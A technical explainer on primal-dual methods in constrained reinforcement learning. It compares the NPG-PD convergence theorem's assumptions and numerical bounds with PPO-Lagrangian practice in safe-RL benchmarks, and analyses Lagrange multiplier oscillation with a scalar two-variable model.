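# Primal-dual convergence theory and the practice of deep constrained reinforcement learning

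## Constrained reinforcement learning and the primal-dual training loop

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect more reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, a rule that gives each available action a probability in each situation. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second signal, called cost, and limits the policy's average cost. A warehouse robot might earn reward for each parcel it delivers and incur cost each time it hits a shelf. Most practitioners enforce the limit by subtracting a multiple of the cost from the reward and adjusting the multiplier while the policy learns. Theorists have proved that versions of this procedure converge to the best policy that stays within the limit. The versions that run on neural networks often exceed the limit during training, and the multiplier can oscillate instead of settling.

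### The problem and its price

The usual formal model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, a cost function and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the weight of later steps. Write J_R(π) for the expected discounted sum of rewards under a policy π, and J_C(π) for the same sum of costs. The task is then:

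maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here d is the cost limit, which a person chooses. The difference J_C(π) − d is the policy's excess, which is positive when the policy breaks the limit. Theoretical papers often require a utility to stay above a threshold instead. Negating the utility and the threshold converts that constraint to the form we use below, where cost must be at most d.

The constraint applies to the average cost, so a policy with an expected cost of 25 may have many episodes with little or no cost and a few with very high cost. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list stricter alternatives, such as a cap on the probability of a high-cost episode or a separate limit in every state, but most of the theory and code address the expected-cost version.

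Ray and his co-authors give two reasons not to simply subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unit of cost. First, a designer can't know before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too low, the agent will be unsafe, and if it is too high, the agent may learn nothing. Second, a fixed penalty takes no account of safety during training, even if the final policy is safe. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement that accompanied the paper, illustrates the alternative with a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. The designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets it.

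That adjustable fine is the Lagrange multiplier, λ. It enters through the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

For a fixed λ, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning objective, equal to the reward minus λ times the cost, plus a constant λd that doesn't depend on the policy. The constraint term slightly raises the objective if the policy is within the limit and lowers it if the policy is over.

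Suppose a robot must reach a series of goals on a floor with hazard zones, and its average cost per episode must not exceed 25. Driving straight through the hazards earns a reward of 20 per episode at a cost of 50, while going around them earns 12 at a cost of 10. With a multiplier of λ, the straight route scores 20 − 25λ and the detour scores 12 + 15λ, so the two are equal at λ = 0.2. If λ is lower, the robot does best to cross every time, which puts it 25 over the limit, and if λ is higher, it does best always to go around, which leaves 15 of the permitted cost unused. The best policy that respects the limit crosses in 37.5% of episodes, for an average cost of 25 and an average reward of 15.

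That mixed policy and the price 0.2 together form a saddle point. At the price λ* = 0.2 no other policy scores higher than 15, and for the mixed policy, whose excess is zero, no other price makes the Lagrangian lower. In general a saddle point (π*, λ*) satisfies

L(π, λ*) ≤ L(π*, λ*) ≤ L(π*, λ) for every policy π and every λ ≥ 0

and its policy solves the constrained problem. For CMDPs such a point exists under the Slater condition, the assumption that some policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare (in the example, the detour does). The example also has an awkward feature that real problems share. At λ* the robot is indifferent between the two routes, so the correct price alone does not pick out the correct policy.

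The optimal multiplier λ* is also the extra reward gained per additional unit of permitted cost. In the example, 40 more units of cost bring 8 more units of reward, or 0.2 per unit. In realistic tasks this rate varies a great deal. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated robot to drive to goals with a learned multiplier. Its average return (summed reward) was 22.8 under a cost limit of 25 and only 6.6 under a limit of 10, a loss of roughly one unit of return per unit of cost avoided. On a task where the robot circles inside a boundary, the returns under the two limits were 41.8 and 42.4, a difference well within the spread across runs. A designer could look for λ* by training one policy at each of many fixed multipliers, as Spoor and colleagues did with 25 values between 0.1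 and 10 on each of eight tasks. Their whole study took 2,480 training runs and about 57,000 CPU core-hours, which is a fair argument for learning the multiplier instead.

### One round of PPO-Lagrangian

Primal-dual methods search for the saddle point by updating both the policy and the multiplier. The primal update improves the policy for the current multiplier, and the dual update raises the multiplier when the measured constraint value is above its limit and lowers it when the value is below. The policy has parameters θ (the weights of a neural network) and step size η_θ. The multiplier has step size η_λ, and the ratio r = η_λ / η_θ sets how fast it moves relative to the policy.

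The standard deep learning version is PPO-Lagrangian. It builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small steps and limits how much each batch of data can change it. The open-source libraries OmniSafe and Safe Policy Optimization (SafePO), the latter released with the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, illustrate how people run it. The example configuration in OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* uses 20,000 environment steps per round and 10 million in total, which makes 500 rounds. The multiplier changes once per round, so it has 500 updates in which to reach λ*.

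At the start of a round, the program runs the current policy for 20,000 steps and stores the observations, actions, rewards and costs. Two other neural networks, the reward critic and the cost critic, estimate the future reward and cost from each state. The program uses these estimates and the recorded outcomes to compute two advantages for every action taken. The reward advantage, A_R, is how much more reward the action leads to than the policy's average in that state, and the cost advantage, A_C, is the same comparison for cost.

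Next comes the price. The source code of OmniSafe takes the mean cost per episode, updates the multiplier with it, and only then updates the policy. The library's own tutorial describes the opposite order, with the multiplier moving after the policy has finished. In the tutorial's order the policy would respond to a price one round older. The rule itself is short:

λ ← max(0, λ + η_λ (measured mean episode cost − d))

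The multiplier λ rises if episodes cost more than the limit, falls if they cost less, and never goes below zero. OmniSafe's implementation differs slightly from this formula. It defines a loss, −λ times the measured excess, and minimises it with whichever standard optimiser the user has configured, so the step need not be proportional to the excess. It then sets λ to zero if the result is negative, and applies an upper bound only if the user sets one. In SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, the optimiser is Adam, which rescales each step using a running record of past gradients, and λ starts at 0.001, so cost has almost no weight at the start of training.

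The cost measurement also lags behind the current policy. OmniSafe (2023) averages episode cost over the last 50 episodes. When episodes last 1,000 steps, a round contains 20 of them, so the average used to update the Lagrange multiplier includes episodes from policies that training has already replaced.

With the new λ in hand, the program merges the two advantages into one:

A = (A_R − λ A_C) / (1 + λ)

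The numerator is the Lagrangian's trade-off applied to a single action. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the combined signal from growing with λ. The weights on reward and cost become 1/(1 + λ) and λ/(1 + λ), which add up to one. At λ = 0 only reward counts, at λ = 1 they count equally, and at λ = 9 cost has 90% of the weight. For a given λ, the division does not change the ranking of policies, but it scales down the raw policy gradient as λ rises. Both libraries divide this way, though the Lagrangian contains no such factor.

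The policy update then runs through the stored data several times in small batches. PPO divides the probability of each recorded action under the new policy by its probability under the old one, and multiplies this ratio by the advantage. SafePO sets the clipping parameter to 0.2, so once the ratio has moved more than 20% from one in the direction that raises this product, further movement no longer increases the objective. The program refits both critics to the observed rewards and costs by least squares in the same passes, so the advantages used in each round come from critics fitted on earlier data. OmniSafe can also stop the passes early if the new policy has drifted too far from the old one.

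The two halves of the loop use slightly different constraints. The multiplier responds to the total cost of an episode, while the critics estimate discounted cost. At SafePO's γ of 0.99, a cost incurred one hundred steps ahead counts for about 37% of its value in the critics' targets but counts in full in the multiplier update.

The name PPO-Lagrangian does not always refer to this algorithm. In a third library, FSRL, the PPO-Lagrangian class by default sets the multiplier with a feedback controller that also responds to the current size of the excess and to how fast it is changing. Results published under the same name can therefore come from different update rules.

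### Benchmarks and learning curves

Most of the experimental evidence comes from two related sets of simulated tasks. Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 18 benchmark environments in which one of three robots (Point, Car or the four-legged Doggo) drives to goals, presses buttons or pushes a box through a cluttered area. Each episode has a new random layout, so the agent cannot memorise a safe path. Its successor, *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), kept these navigation tasks, added robots and obstacles, and introduced velocity tasks, in which a simulated walker or runner earns reward for moving fast and incurs cost for its speed. The usual cost limit is 25 per episode.

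On the velocity tasks, PPO without a constraint incurred 7 to 38 times the permitted cost. Ji and colleagues report that PPO-Lagrangian reduced the cost by 98% but also reduced the reward by 45%. The navigation tasks were harder. In their results, PPO-Lagrangian finished above the limit on 6 of 20, including the simplest robot's goal task, where its cost was 1.5 times the limit. An older implementation of the algorithm had a cost of 0.77 times the limit on the same task. Because two implementations of one algorithm can differ this much, a single benchmark result is weak evidence about primal-dual methods in general.

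Learning curves in this literature usually plot two averages against the number of environment steps: return per episode and summed cost per episode. Ray and colleagues recommend also reporting the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps, because the first two averages, read at the end of training, leave out what happened earlier. Averaging also hides oscillation. A run whose episode cost swings between 5 and 45 can average 25 over its final stretch and appear to satisfy a cost limit of 25. When several runs oscillate out of step with each other, their mean curve can look flat even though every run is still swinging.

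### Two failures and a question

One failure is that the policy breaks the limit during training, sometimes by a wide margin. The other is that the multiplier oscillates, which makes the cost oscillate too. Ji and colleagues compared PPO-Lagrangian with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a method that computes its penalty afresh at each update. Both oscillated around the limit, but PPO-Lagrangian spent more of its training far above or far below it. OmniSafe's *Case Study* similarly reports that PPO-Lagrangian produced larger extremes of cost than three alternatives, and attributes this to the difficulty of choosing the multiplier's initial value and learning rate. That explanation is plausible, but the comparison changes the whole algorithm and does not vary those two settings, so it cannot confirm the cause.

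The convergence theory gives a more systematic list of possible causes for the constraint violations and the unstable multiplier. Its main theorem for comparison concerns natural policy gradient primal-dual (NPG-PD), which alternates the same two updates but uses a more idealised policy step. The theorem assumes exact gradients, while the deep version relies on critics trained on 20,000 steps of data. It also assumes a strictly feasible policy with a known margin, which few users compute. The theorem sets step sizes by a formula, while users set them in a configuration file. Its guarantee applies to an average over all the policies produced during training, but practitioners keep only the last one. Which of these assumptions fail in practice, and does their failure cause the observed problems? Some of the problems could have other causes. Because the theorem concerns averages, it may permit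 large violations even when every assumption holds, and its proof does not cover details such as the 50-episode window.

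## What the convergence theorem guarantees, in numbers

*Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proved that NPG-PD approaches the best policy that satisfies the cost limit, and gave a rate. Most earlier proofs for primal-dual methods on CMDPs were either asymptotic, showing that a method converges eventually but not how fast, or local, meaning the method could settle on a policy that beats only the policies close to it.

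### The theorem

The theorem applies to a CMDP with finitely many states and actions. The reward for each step lies between 0 and 1, so the discounted total J_R lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99. Ding and colleagues write the constraint in terms of a utility, also between 0 and 1 per step, whose discounted total must be at least b. If we define the cost of a step as one minus its utility, costs stay in the same range and the discounted totals of cost and utility add up to 1/(1−γ). The constraint then becomes J_C ≤ d, with d = 1/(1−γ) − b. Any shortfall in utility below b equals the excess in cost above d, so the constants in the theorem stay the same.

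The policy is a table with one adjustable number θ(s, a) for each state s and action a, and the probability of an action in a state is proportional to exp θ(s, a). This is the tabular softmax policy. In each of T rounds, the algorithm has the exact expected cost of the current policy π_t and the exact advantage of every action in every state. It makes two updates:

π_{t+1}(a|s) ∝ π_t(a|s) · exp( η_θ A_t(s, a) / (1−γ) )

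λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η_λ (J_C(π_t) − d), clipped to the interval [0, 2/((1−γ)ξ)]

Here A_t = A_R − λ_t A_C is the advantage at the current price. The number ξ is the Slater margin, which means that some policy has an expected cost of at most d − ξ. In the proof, training starts from a uniform policy and λ = 0. The step sizes are η_θ = 2 log|A|, where |A| is the number of actions, and η_λ = 2(1−γ)/√T. With π* as the best policy within the limit, Theorem 9 of Ding and colleagues then guarantees:

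average reward gap: (1/T) Σ (J_R(π*) − J_R(π_t)) ≤ 7 / ((1−γ)² √T)

average violation: max(0, (1/T) Σ (J_C(π_t) − d)) ≤ (2/ξ + 4ξ) / ((1−γ)² √T)

Neither bound depends on the number of states or actions. Both shrink in proportion to 1/√T, so halving them takes four times as many rounds. Both apply to averages over training, so safe rounds can offset unsafe ones in the second sum. They don't cover the final policy, which needs separate theorems such as the one in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026).

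The bound allows a small positive average violation at any finite T. Ding and colleagues show how to remove it by running the algorithm against a slightly stricter limit, d − δ. For a small enough accuracy ε, setting δ proportional to ε and running for a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε² brings the average violation to zero, with an average reward gap also proportional to ε.

### What each assumption does in the proof

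The proof treats the policy and the multiplier as two players that each learn from experience, and it bounds each player's regret. A player's regret is how much worse its sequence of choices did than one fixed choice would have done.

The policy's regret depends on exact advantages. A standard identity, the performance difference lemma, expresses the gap between π* and π_t through the advantages of π_t:

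J_R(π*) − J_R(π_t) = (1/(1−γ)) · (average of A_R over the states and actions that π* visits)

The same identity holds for cost. The policy update, known in online learning as the multiplicative-weights update, has these advantages in its exponent, so when π_t falls well short of π*, the update moves it towards π*. The total movement towards π* cannot exceed the starting distance. That distance is at most log|A| from a uniform policy, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Setting η_θ to 2 log|A| cancels this term, so the result does not depend on the number of actions.

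A second term comes from rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to one. It is no larger than a multiple of the round's improvement in the Lagrangian at the current price. At a fixed price these improvements would also add up to a bounded total. Because the price moves between rounds, a remainder proportional to η_λ is left over. Together these steps give:

(1/T) Σ [ J_R(π*) − J_R(π_t) + λ_t (J_C(π_t) − J_C(π*)) ] ≤ log|A|/(η_θ T) + 1/((1−γ)² T) + 2η_λ/(1−γ)³

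If the advantages contained errors, each round would add an error term to the right-hand side, and nothing in the sum would cancel it.

The multiplier's regret compares the prices λ_t with a fixed price λ. Each update changes the squared distance between λ_t and λ by a computable amount, and adding up these changes from λ = 0 at the start gives:

(1/T) Σ (λ − λ_t)(J_C(π_t) − d) ≤ λ²/(2η_λ T) + η_λ/(2(1−γ)²)

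The first term on the right stays small only if the comparison multiplier is bounded, and the proof uses no value above 2/((1−γ)ξ). A smaller η_λ shrinks the second term but enlarges the first. A step size proportional to 1/√T balances the two, which gives the theorem its 1/√T rate.

The tabular proof would still hold without the upper clip on the multiplier λ_t, because only the comparison multiplier has to be bounded. The clip becomes necessary in the versions of the theorem with inexact gradients, because λ_t then multiplies every error in the cost advantage.

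Since π* respects the limit, adding the two inequalities cancels λ_t and leaves one statement, valid for every fixed λ from 0 to 2/((1−γ)ξ):

average reward gap + λ · average excess ≤ a quantity that shrinks as 1/√T

Setting λ to zero gives the reward bound, which is why ξ does not appear in it.

The violation bound needs two more steps, and the first is averaging. A policy update improves only the combination of reward and cost weighted by the multiplier, so either one alone can get worse in a given round. The proof therefore uses averages over rounds, and must show that some policy attains them. To do this, it uses the occupancy measure, a table of how often, with discounting, a policy visits each state and action. Reward and cost are both weighted sums over this table. The average of the tables from T rounds is also the table of some policy, so that policy has exactly the average reward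 and the average cost.

Averaging the parameters θ of two policies that satisfy a constraint can produce a policy that violates it. Ding and colleagues construct a small CMDP in which two policies each have a utility of 0.917, above the threshold of 0.9, but the policy with parameters halfway between theirs has a utility of only 0.75.

The other step uses the Slater condition to cap how much extra reward a policy can earn by exceeding the limit. Without that cap, the sum of the reward gap and the excess weighted by the multiplier could be small even when the excess is large, because the extra reward could offset the weighted excess. The Slater condition implies that λ* is at most 1/((1−γ)ξ), and a policy that exceeds the limit by v can earn at most λ* v more reward than π*.

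In the robot example of the previous section, λ* is 0.2 and the best permitted policy earns 15. A policy that exceeds the limit by 5 can earn at most 16. With a multiplier of 0.2, the penalty for the excess is 1, which cancels the extra reward, and the same happens for any mix of the two routes. With a multiplier of 0.4, the penalty is 2 and the sum of the reward gap (−1) and the penalty is 1, so a sum near zero rules out a large excess. The proof sets the comparison value of the multiplier to 2/((1−γ)ξ) because this is always at least twice λ*. A small margin ξ makes the comparison value large, which raises the multiplier's regret and produces the 2/ξ in the violation bound.

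### The bounds at γ = 0.99

With γ = 0.99, the reward bound is 70,000/√T. Every policy's value lies between 0 and 100, so no gap can exceed 100, and the bound is uninformative until T exceeds 490,000. In general, the threshold is 49/(1−γ)² rounds, which is 4,900 at γ = 0.9 and 49 million at γ = 0.999.

The violation bound also depends on the margin ξ. The usual benchmark limit is 25 per episode of 1,000 steps, or 0.025 per step, which corresponds to a discounted limit of about 2.5 if cost arises evenly over time. Cost cannot be negative, so ξ is at most 2.5, and it reaches that value only if some policy incurs no cost. In this most favourable case, the published bound is 108,000/√T.

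Part of that figure comes from simplifying the bound. The expression 2/ξ + 4ξ grows once ξ passes 0.7, although more room under the limit should not make the problem harder. The theorem states 4ξ/(1−γ)², but the last line of the proof has 4ξ/(1−γ), which is a hundred times smaller at γ = 0.99. Substituting the step sizes directly into that last line gives about 5,000/√T.

The table converts rounds into environment steps at 20,000 steps per round. The first row matches OmniSafe's example configuration. The third row matches the 500 million steps in each run of the benchmark *CRAX* (2026), if they were divided into batches of 20,000.

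| Rounds (T) | Environment steps | Reward bound | Violation bound, as published | Violation bound, before simplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 million | 3,130 | 4,830 | 224 |
| 1,750 | 35 million | 1,673 | 2,582 | 120 |
| 25,000 | 500 million | 443 | 683 | 32 |
| 490,000 | 9.8 billion | 100 | 154 | 7 |
| 49 million | 980 billion | 10 | 15 | 0.7 |

A deep RL run of 35 million steps, at 20,000 steps per round, has 1,750 rounds. After that many rounds, the theorem's bound on the reward gap is almost 17 times the largest possible gap. Even the sharper bound on constraint violation is above 97.5, the largest violation possible when the limit is 2.5, and it takes about 4 million rounds to fall to 2.5. Counting each batch as a round makes the guarantee look stronger than it is, because the theorem requires exact values and a batch yields only estimates.

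### Why a loose bound does not predict failure

A bound of 1,673 on a quantity that cannot exceed 100 holds for any algorithm, including one that chooses actions at random. It therefore provides no evidence about whether primal-dual training will work in 1,750 rounds. The theorem covers every CMDP that meets its assumptions, so the proof replaces several quantities with their largest possible values.

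One of these replacements accounts for most of the reward bound. It allows the excess to be as large as 100 in every round, which would move the multiplier as far as possible each time, and it contributes 4 of the 7 in the numerator. If the excess instead stays within 2.5 of zero throughout training, the multiplier moves at most a fortieth as far, and the same proof gives a reward bound of about 30 after 1,750 rounds. This guarantee is weak but nontrivial on a scale of 100. Nobody can claim it before training, because the size of the excess depends on how training goes, and unconstrained policies on the velocity tasks incur many times the permitted cost.

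Experiments by Ding and colleagues support the same conclusion. They trained six simulated robots to move under a speed limit, using a sample-based version of NPG-PD. On two of the robots, it earned more reward than four other methods, including PPO-Lagrangian, at similar cost. On a third, the one-legged Hopper, oscillation early in training slowed its convergence. The ranking of methods is tentative because each task used only three random seeds, but the algorithm clearly learned in runs where its worst-case bounds guarantee nothing useful.

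### Sampled gradients and restricted policies

A neural network of practical size cannot represent every possible policy, and no one can compute its gradients exactly. Ding and colleagues extend their theorem to smoothly parametrised policies with approximate gradients, using step sizes of 1/√T for both updates. The bound on the expected average reward gap becomes:

C / ((1−γ)⁵ √T) + ((1 + 2/ξ) / (1−γ)²) · ( √ε_bias + √(κ ε_est / (1−γ)) )

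The estimation error ε_est comes from fitting the gradient to limited data, so more data reduces it. The factor κ measures how poorly the data cover the situations that π* would visit. The transfer error ε_bias is the squared error, in those situations, of the best possible fit to the current policy's data. For a given policy class, more rounds or more data will not remove it.

At γ = 0.99 and ξ = 2.5, the formula multiplies √ε_bias by 18,000. Advantages can be as large as 100, but a typical error of 0.006 in them is enough to make the bound uninformative, however long training lasts. The first term is also worse than before. Because C is at least 1, this term takes at least 10¹⁶ rounds to fall to 100.

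When the algorithm estimates everything from sampled trajectories and ε_bias is zero, the number of trajectories needed to reach an error of ε grows as 1/ε⁴, so halving the error takes 16 times as many trajectories.

*Finite-Time Complexity of Online Primal-Dual Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm* (Zeng, Doan and Romberg, 2021) analyzes an algorithm whose critic learns in a way closer to practice. The algorithm updates a tabular critic, the policy and the multiplier after every step of one continuing trajectory. The error shrinks roughly as K^(−1/6) in the number of steps K, so halving it takes about 64 times as many steps. Clipping the multiplier still requires a known ξ, and the result still concerns an average over training.

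Such results give extra weight to errors in the cost estimates. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an averaged bound consisting of a term that falls as T^(−1/4) plus estimation errors multiplied by factors of about 2/((1−γ)ξ). This quantity is also the upper limit on the Lagrange multiplier in NPG-PD, and it equals 80 in the running example.

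*PPO-EAL* (2026) gives a different, asymptotic guarantee for a PPO-type update that adds a penalty term to the Lagrangian. It proves convergence to points that satisfy the first-order conditions for an optimum but may not be globally optimal. The proof requires the multiplier's updates to become ever slower relative to the policy's.

### The assumptions beside deep practice

The theorem's policy step has no direct counterpart in most deep experiments. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), which builds on OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian, uses separate networks with two hidden layers of 64 units for the policy and for each critic. The policy draws a continuous action from a Gaussian distribution, so the prescribed step size, 2 log|A|, is infinite. With a finite set of actions, the step is still very large. With four actions and γ = 0.99, one round multiplies the weight of an action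 with an advantage of 0.01 by 16, relative to one with zero advantage. PPO's clipping, by contrast, removes the incentive to change a probability by more than about 20%.

For 1,750 rounds at γ = 0.99, the theorem's formula gives a multiplier step of 0.0005, much smaller than the defaults in three codebases. *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs* (Baelde, 2026) lists these defaults as 0.035 in OmniSafe and SafePO, and 0.05 in OpenAI's original implementation. All three set the policy's learning rate to 0.0003, so r, the ratio of the multiplier's step to the policy's, is between 117 and 167. In the theorem, with four actions, r is about 0.0002. The two ratios are in different units because the theorem's policy is a table and the codebases' policies are networks. Baelde also points out that the default ratios are upper bounds, because the policy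 takes many gradient steps for each multiplier step. Still, the theorem does not support the default values.

Other researchers choose the settings by trial. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) swept both the multiplier's step size and the cost limit for its Lagrangian baseline, then selected the settings with the fewest violations among those that solved the task. *Constrained Flow Policy Updates* (2026) sets the multiplier's learning rate and upper cap separately for each task. *RECREG* (2026) uses the same cap of 100 for discount factors of 0.95 and 0.99. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the theorem's formula gives that cap only when the Slater margin is 0.4 for a discount factor of 0.95 and 2 for 0.99.

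The table below compares each assumption with common practice. A typical deep RL run violates nearly all of them at once, so a failed run alone is not enough to determine which violation caused the failure.

| Assumption in the theorem | Its job in the proof | Usual deep practice |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular softmax policy over finitely many actions | Makes every policy reachable, so no approximation error remains | Neural network, often with continuous actions |
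| Exact advantages | Bound the policy's regret | Learned critics, fitted to batches of recent data |
| Exact expected cost, the same quantity in both updates | Lets the λ_t terms cancel when the two regrets are added | Cost critic for the policy, raw measured episode cost for the multiplier (Baelde) |
| Natural gradient step with η_θ = 2 log\|A\| | Removes the number of actions from the bound | Clipped PPO step with a learning rate near 0.0003 |
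| η_λ = 2(1−γ)/√T, with T fixed in advance | Balances the two parts of the multiplier's regret | Library default or a value from a sweep |
| Strictly feasible policy with known margin ξ | Turns a Lagrangian gap into a bound on violation | Margin usually not computed |
| Multiplier clipped at 2/((1−γ)ξ) | Limits the effect of errors once gradients are inexact | No upper cap, or a chosen number such as 100 (*RECREG*) |
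| Average over all T policies | Turns summed regret into a rate and supplies a single policy with the average reward and cost | Final policy only, as in the evaluations of *CRAX* |

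## Step sizes and the oscillation of the multiplier

The convergence proofs that build on Vivek Borkar's 2005 work on CMDPs require the multiplier to change much more slowly than the policy, but the standard codebases give the multiplier a learning rate more than a hundred times the policy's. In a two-variable model of the training loop that can be solved by hand, once the ratio of the multiplier's rate to the policy's passes a threshold, the two circle the solution instead of settling directly. It is harder than it looks to tell from the configured learning rates whether real runs are above that threshold.

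### Which variable should be slow

In Borkar's algorithm, as Baelde summarises it, the critic learns fastest, the policy more slowly, and the multiplier slowest. The step sizes shrink during training, the multiplier's faster than the policy's, so their ratio r tends to zero. Eventually the multiplier barely moves in the time the policy needs to adapt.

This separation splits the proof into two easier problems. The proof can hold the multiplier constant while analysing the policy, which leaves ordinary reinforcement learning. It can then analyse the multiplier as if the policy were already optimal for the current λ. The best achievable value of the Lagrangian is a convex function of λ, and the optimal policy's excess gives its slope, so updating the multiplier reduces to gradient descent on a convex function.

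Bhatnagar and Lakshmanan kept the same ordering in 2012, as did Panda and Bhatnagar in 2024. The underlying two-timescale theorem holds whichever variable is slow, and Baelde points out that Borkar noted that the policy and the multiplier could swap timescales. But the theorem requires the gap between the timescales to keep widening, so no codebase with constant learning rates meets this requirement.

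The proof of NPG-PD's guarantee adds up regrets and never holds the multiplier fixed. The tabular version has a slow multiplier, because η_λ shrinks with the number of rounds while η_θ stays constant. The version for approximate gradients uses 1/√T for both, which makes r equal to 1. Convergence in general therefore does not require a slow multiplier, though one family of proofs does.

The default ratios, 117 in OmniSafe and SafePO and 167 in OpenAI's original code, come from Baelde's reading of the repositories in August 2026. SafePO's documentation confirms its rates of 0.035 and 0.0003, while OmniSafe sets the multiplier's rate in its configuration, not in its source code.

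People who use these libraries often describe the multiplier as slow anyway. OmniSafe's guide to Lagrangian methods calls its rule a "slow update", and Spoor and colleagues say that λ moves on the slower timescale, then train with OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian. The description is accurate if it refers to the number of updates, since each round updates the multiplier once and the policy many times.

### The scalar loop

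Baelde's model gives the policy a single parameter θ. The reward is −aθ²/2 and the excess is cθ + b, which must be at most zero. The curvature a measures how sharply reward falls as θ moves away from 0, its best value when cost is ignored. The sensitivity c measures how much the cost changes with θ. The number b is the excess at θ = 0, and it is positive, so the best unconstrained policy breaks the limit. Plain gradient steps then give:

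θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η_θ (aθ_t + cλ_t)

λ_{t+1} = max(0, λ_t + η_λ (cθ_t + b))

Both stop moving at θ* = −b/c and λ* = ab/c². Write x for the distance of θ from θ*, and y for the distance of λ from λ*. As long as λ stays above zero, the constants cancel and leave:

x_{t+1} = (1 − η_θ a) x_t − η_θ c y_t

y_{t+1} = η_λ c x_t + y_t

The step matrix therefore has the rows (1 − η_θ a, −η_θ c) and (η_λ c, 1). The two terms containing c, which have opposite signs, produce the oscillation. Cost above the limit pushes the multiplier up, and a multiplier above λ* pushes the cost down. The multiplier rises until the cost returns to the limit, so it is at its peak at that moment. The policy keeps moving, which takes the cost well below the limit, and the multiplier then starts to fall.

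The eigenvalues z of the matrix determine whether this happens. They solve

z² − (2 − η_θ a) z + (1 − η_θ a + η_θ η_λ c²) = 0

and the discriminant of this equation is η_θ² a² − 4 η_θ η_λ c². If it is negative, the eigenvalues are complex numbers and the loop oscillates. Dividing by η_θ² turns that into a condition on the ratio of the step sizes:

r > a² / (4c²)

The swings die out if the product of the eigenvalues is below one, which requires η_λ c² < a. For small steps, they die out at a rate of about η_θ a/2 per update, and their angular frequency is about c√(η_θ η_λ). Dividing the first by the second gives the damping ratio:

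ζ ≈ (a / 2c) / √r

A loop with a damping ratio ζ of 1 or more returns to its solution without overshooting. When ζ is below 1, each swing from one extreme to the other is exp(−πζ/√(1 − ζ²)) times as large as the previous one.

Once the loop oscillates, raising the multiplier's learning rate η_λ makes the oscillations more frequent and slightly delays settling. The decay rate is approximately η_θ a/2, which does not depend on η_λ, but a closer approximation is η_θ (a − η_λ c²)/2, which decreases as η_λ grows.

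### What the ratio changes

The table shows the model's results for a = c = 1 and a policy rate of 0.0003. Training starts from the best unconstrained policy with λ = 0, and each variable takes one step per update.

| Ratio r | Damping ratio ζ | Kept per half-swing | Updates until cost first meets the limit | Highest λ, as a multiple of λ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.00 | no swing | never quite (10% of the excess left after 25,900) | 1 |
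| 1 | 0.50 | 16% | 8,060 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 60% | 1,850 | 3.4 |
| 117 | 0.046 | 86% | 500 | 11 |
| 167 | 0.039 | 89% | 420 | 13 |

Suppose the unconstrained policy's cost is 25 over the limit. At r = 1, the cost falls slowly to the limit and then dips about 4 below it. At r = 117, the cost reaches the limit 16 times sooner, but by then the multiplier is 11 times too high, so the cost keeps falling to about 22 below the limit.

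The linear description no longer holds after that first swing. λ falls quickly to zero and stays there because the update rule does not allow negative values. With no penalty, the policy drifts back towards the limit from the safe side, which takes about 2,100 updates at r = 117. When it crosses the limit again, λ starts from zero, and the next peak in the excess is at most 2ζb, or about 2 in this example. The swings shrink by the 14% per half-swing that the table implies only from this point on.

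So a fast multiplier, started in the usual way on a noiseless problem, should cause one severe overcorrection and then small oscillations in the cost. In the benchmark runs, however, the cost keeps swinging until the end of training. This loop can explain those runs only if a continuing disturbance sustains the oscillation.

A small disturbance can cause large oscillations in a weakly damped loop. Baelde adds a sine wave of amplitude A to the constraint level in the model. If the wave is very slow, the multiplier follows the moving optimum, and its peak-to-peak swing is 2Aa/c² whatever the step sizes. At the worst frequency, the swing is larger by a factor of about rc²/a², which is 117 at the OmniSafe and SafePO defaults with a = c = 1. In Baelde's numerical checks, the measured worst case was between 1.00 and 1.47 times this prediction. At the worst frequency, a wave with an amplitude of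 1% of b is enough to drive the multiplier to zero.

Measurement error can also disturb the loop, because the mean episode cost is noisy with only 20 episodes in a round. If each measurement in the model has an independent error with standard deviation s, the multiplier never settles. With η_λ = 0.035 and r = 117, its long-run standard deviation is about 1.4s. Raising the policy's rate until r = 1 reduces this to about 0.19s. Both figures assume that λ stays above zero.

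### Where the reduction stops

The model describes small movements around one solution. Its linear part does not cover large early swings, which matter most for safety, as the 22-unit dip shows. The model also has one parameter, whereas a network has thousands. Baelde notes that reducing many parameters to one is exact only if the direction in which cost changes fastest lines up with a principal direction of the Lagrangian's curvature. Otherwise the reduction is an approximation, and Baelde gives no bound on its error.

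A further assumption is that a is positive, meaning that one policy is strictly better than its neighbours at λ*. This assumption fails for the robot that must choose between a straight route and a detour. At λ* = 0.2, every mixture of its two routes scores 15, so the Lagrangian has no curvature in that direction and a = 0. This makes the damping ratio zero for every r. When both variables are updated simultaneously, the swings grow slowly until λ reaches zero or the robot uses one route exclusively. No choice of learning rates prevents this, not even the slow multiplier used in the asymptotic proofs. With a very slow multiplier, the robot would switch abruptly from one route to the other each time λ passed 0.2.

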